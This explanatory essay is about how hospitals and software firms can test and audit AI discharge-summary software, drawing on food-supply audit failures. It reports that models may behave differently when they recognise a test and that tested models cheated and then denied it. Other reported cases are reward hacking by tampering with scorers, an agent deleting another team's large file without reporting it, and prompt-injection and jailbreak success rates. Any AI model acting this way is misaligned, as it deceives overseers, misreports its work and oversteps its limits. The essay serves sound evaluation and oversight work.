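Suppose the discharge software recommends a dangerous dose once in 10,000 summaries, and the software firm tries it on 1,000 independent cases. By the formula used earlier for milk cartons, the chance of seeing no failure at all is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 90%.

If hospitals then use the software a million times, they should expect about 100 dangerous recommendations.

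The clean result rules out a very bad product, because the firm would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure if the failure rate were above about 0.3%. But a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses, so the product could still cause a great deal of harm.

To have a 95% chance of catching the one-in-10,000 fault, the firm would need about 30,000 cases. Generating that many summaries is easy, but a pharmacist who spent two minutes checking each one would need 1,000 hours. A program can compare doses with the patient's record much faster, but it finds only the kinds of error it was written to detect.

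Choosing test cases well can help more than adding more of them. Suppose the dangerous doses occur only in patients who take a particular combination of drugs. One patient in 1,000 takes it, and the software gets one in ten of their summaries wrong, so the overall rate is still one in 10,000. A random set of 1,000 cases would contain about one such patient. If a pharmacist suspected the combination and picked 30 patients who take it, the test would have a 96% chance of finding the fault.

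### Why real tests tell a buyer less

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and resemble real use. A thousand cases made by rewording fifty letters may provide little more evidence than the original fifty. A children's hospital and a hospital for the elderly use the software on very different patients, so a failure rate measured in one may be wrong for the other.

Another problem is that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being evaluated. Anthropic warns of this and found signs of such awareness in some of its own audit runs. Milk testing does not have this problem, because bacteria do not respond to an inspection. If the discharge model made its dangerous error only a tenth as often when it recognised a test, a run of 1,000 tests would have a 99% chance of missing the error. More tests of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the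 error rate in tests the model recognises.

The software firm can make the model less likely to recognize that it is being tested by replaying real patient notes, with the names removed, through the same software that doctors use. It should also keep checking a sample of letters after launch, when the cases are live.

Asking the model whether it followed the rules is a poor check. The AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it afterwards. A passed test may not mean much either if the model found a way round the task, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes as a long-known problem. A buyer should therefore read some transcripts of tests the model passed.

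### Gray Swan's comparison of suppliers

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models. One benchmark measures reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task, for example by tampering with the program that scores the work.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test that puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

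| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
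| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom models is much too large to be due to chance. The order of models with similar scores is less certain, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The figures are averages over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. It would still be a bad choice for a buyer whose work resembled that scenario. Buyers can check for this in the results for each environment, which Gray Swan publishes free.

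The models' ranking changes with the hazard. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email. InternetUA reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the best results on the prompt-injection test, at 2.3% and 2.5%, while attackers had a 94.3% chance of breaking Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL within 15 different attacks. If the hospital's software only drafts text, it has few opportunities to cheat in the ways Gray Swan tested. But it reads letters from outside, so the hospital might reasonably give prompt injection more weight.

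Some safety scores understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse failed in 1.4% of single attempts and Gemini 4 Neon's in 5.7%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once within about 50 tries against Astra and 12 against Neon. Gray Swan found that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

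The tracker's scenarios also don't use this hospital's records or the software firm's instructions. Anthropic cautions that models in its own audits may differ partly because testers failed to find the version of a scenario that would make a particular model misbehave.

Gray Swan is reasonably but not fully independent. It pays for the public tests itself, has a written policy on conflicts of interest and keeps control of the results. However, it sells private evaluations to AI developers and is building 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it rates. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models have the lowest cheating rates. Nvidia's poor result suggests that working with Gray Swan does not secure a good score, but a buyer would still be safer if a second evaluator repeated the tests.

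### When the model changes after approval

A biscuit maker that approves a dairy then receives much the same milk powder for years, but a developer can replace a hosted model while the product built on it keeps its name. In Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5, so a buyer that approved "Anthropic" as a supplier would have approved two quite different products. Newer versions are not always better, as the AI Security Institute found with GPT-6 Astra.

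New model versions also come out too often for a yearly check, the usual interval for auditing suppliers of the most hazardous food ingredients. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and by mid-November Gray Swan was reporting on GPT-6.2 Astra.

The software firm's contracts with the developer and the hospital should therefore cover three things:

- **Version records.** The software stores the model version, the hidden instructions and the filter settings with every summary, so that the firm can later find all the letters a faulty version wrote.
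- **Notice.** The developer gives, say, 30 days' warning before it withdraws a version and keeps the old one running in the meantime.
- **Repeat testing.** The software firm runs its tests on the new version and switches only if the results stay within a limit it set beforehand.

Developers commonly offer dated versions of their hosted models, so a small firm can often get something like the first two without special terms. The notice period needs an exception for urgent repairs. If a developer discovers that attackers can extract patient data, it should fix the model at once and tell its customers the same day.

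The firm can also watch for unannounced changes. Suppose it runs 500 cases every night, drawn at random from a large private collection, and normally averages five failures, or 1%. If the alarm goes off at ten or more failures, a rise in the failure rate to 3% would set it off on about 93% of nights. With no change in the failure rate, it would still go off on about 3% of nights, or roughly once a month, which is tolerable if the firm responds by running a larger test.

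With open weights, a buyer can keep the same model file for as long as it likes, but it then has to find out about faults and install better versions itself.

### The auditors in the White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December, the companies agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee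 meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The table compares these commitments with the failures in food supply.

| Question | Position under the dated commitments | Comparable food failure | What a buyer could ask the developer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | Each developer hires its own, so it will presumably pay | Conflict of interest: PCA, the peanut company, paid the auditor who rated it "superior" | The auditor's fee and any other work it does for the developer |
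| What may the auditor see? | Not specified | Hidden data: PCA kept its positive *Salmonella* tests to itself | A list of the records the auditor requested and those it did not get |
| Who receives the findings? | Not specified, though a board committee is meant to review compliance | Hidden data: PCA's other customers did not know that Nestlé had rejected it | The report, or a summary that includes the faults |
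| What sanctions exist? | None for missing a date | Weak enforcement: USDA could not close Supreme Beef for failing its tests | The right to leave the contract after a serious finding |
| What standard does the auditor apply? | Each company's internal standards are due a month after it hires the auditor | Unrecognised hazard: Jensen Farms scored 96% on a form that did not control *Listeria* | The standard, with evidence that it controls the hazard |

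The last row may matter most. Even an honest auditor with full access can only report that a company follows its own rules, and those rules may be weak. Buyers also can't tell good models from bad ones by whether the company signed the accord, since the models with the lowest and highest cheating rates in Gray Swan's test both came from companies that signed.

Companies normally pay their own financial auditors, but the law restricts what else those auditors may sell them, and regulators inspect the auditors' work. Some people in the auditing business want similar rules for AI. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI audits and could gain from rules that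 favour established firms. Still, food companies often chose the cheapest audit, so the worry about undercutting is sensible.

Sanctions could come later, since Washington is considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. For now, a company faces no penalty for missing a date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Illinois has gone further and legally requires audits of AI developers, but Bramwell (2026) objects in the column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the profession the law describes does not exist yet.

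Legally requiring a company to hire an auditor doesn't give that auditor tested methods. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that the US government has a framework for evaluating the most capable models but decided not to publish it. Buyers therefore can't use it to judge an auditor's work.

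The accord also covers only the six companies, and the medical-software firm has not signed it. An audit of OpenAI or Google would leave the same gap as the applesauce importer's checks, because it would not cover the software firm's later changes to the model.

Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, argues more generally that audits only produce information, which other people have to act on. A hospital can act by refusing to buy, as Nestlé did, without waiting for a regulator.

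### One evaluation for many buyers

Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same discharge software, which makes a dangerous error in one summary out of 10,000. If each hospital runs its own 1,000 tests, about 905 will see nothing wrong. Most of the others will see a single bad dose and may dismiss it as a fluke. If the hospitals pool their results, they will have about 100 failures, probably enough to notice that all the patients took the same two drugs.

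Pooling also saves money. If a decent evaluation costs $100,000, 1,000 hospitals would spend $100 million on separate ones. A shared evaluation with ten times the budget would cost $1 million, or $1,000 per hospital. Few small hospitals could afford their own evaluation, so without a shared one they would often have none.

A developer might show its training and incident records to one evaluator under a strict confidentiality agreement, but it is unlikely to show them to a thousand customers. The agreement must let the evaluator warn every buyer about a serious fault. Otherwise, the hospitals might not learn of it, just as the biscuit maker could not see the supermarket's audit of its dairy.

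The test questions need some secrecy too. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that they don't end up in training data, which means outsiders can't judge whether the questions are any good. An evaluator could publish old questions when it replaces them and let a second evaluator inspect the current ones.

Publishing the results can lead suppliers to improve as well as inform buyers, as it seems to have done with chicken plants. Kolter hopes the tracker will lead developers to compete on safety. But developers may also learn to do well on the published benchmarks without becoming much safer in other ways, so an evaluator has to keep changing its tests.

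The strongest reason for separate checks is that a shared evaluator's mistake affects everybody who relies on it, as with AIB's rating of PCA. After exchanging safety tests with OpenAI, Anthropic concluded that no single research team can explore all the useful ideas for evaluations, according to a quotation in VentureBeat, a technology news site. The hospitals should therefore pay for two evaluators that use different methods, which would still cost each hospital only $2,000 in the example.

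Shared tests are a good way to check a general model for cheating, vulnerability to prompt injection and help with dangerous tasks, because every buyer wants the same answers. But they can't entirely replace local tests. The software firm still has to test its finished product, and each hospital should try it on a few hundred of its own cases, including the rarest and most complicated.

A hospital purchasing group could run the scheme. Members would pay a flat fee, and the group would bar its evaluators from selling services to the developers they test. The evaluators would still need a developer's permission to see anything beyond the model's answers, but a thousand hospitals buying together could make that permission a condition of the sale.
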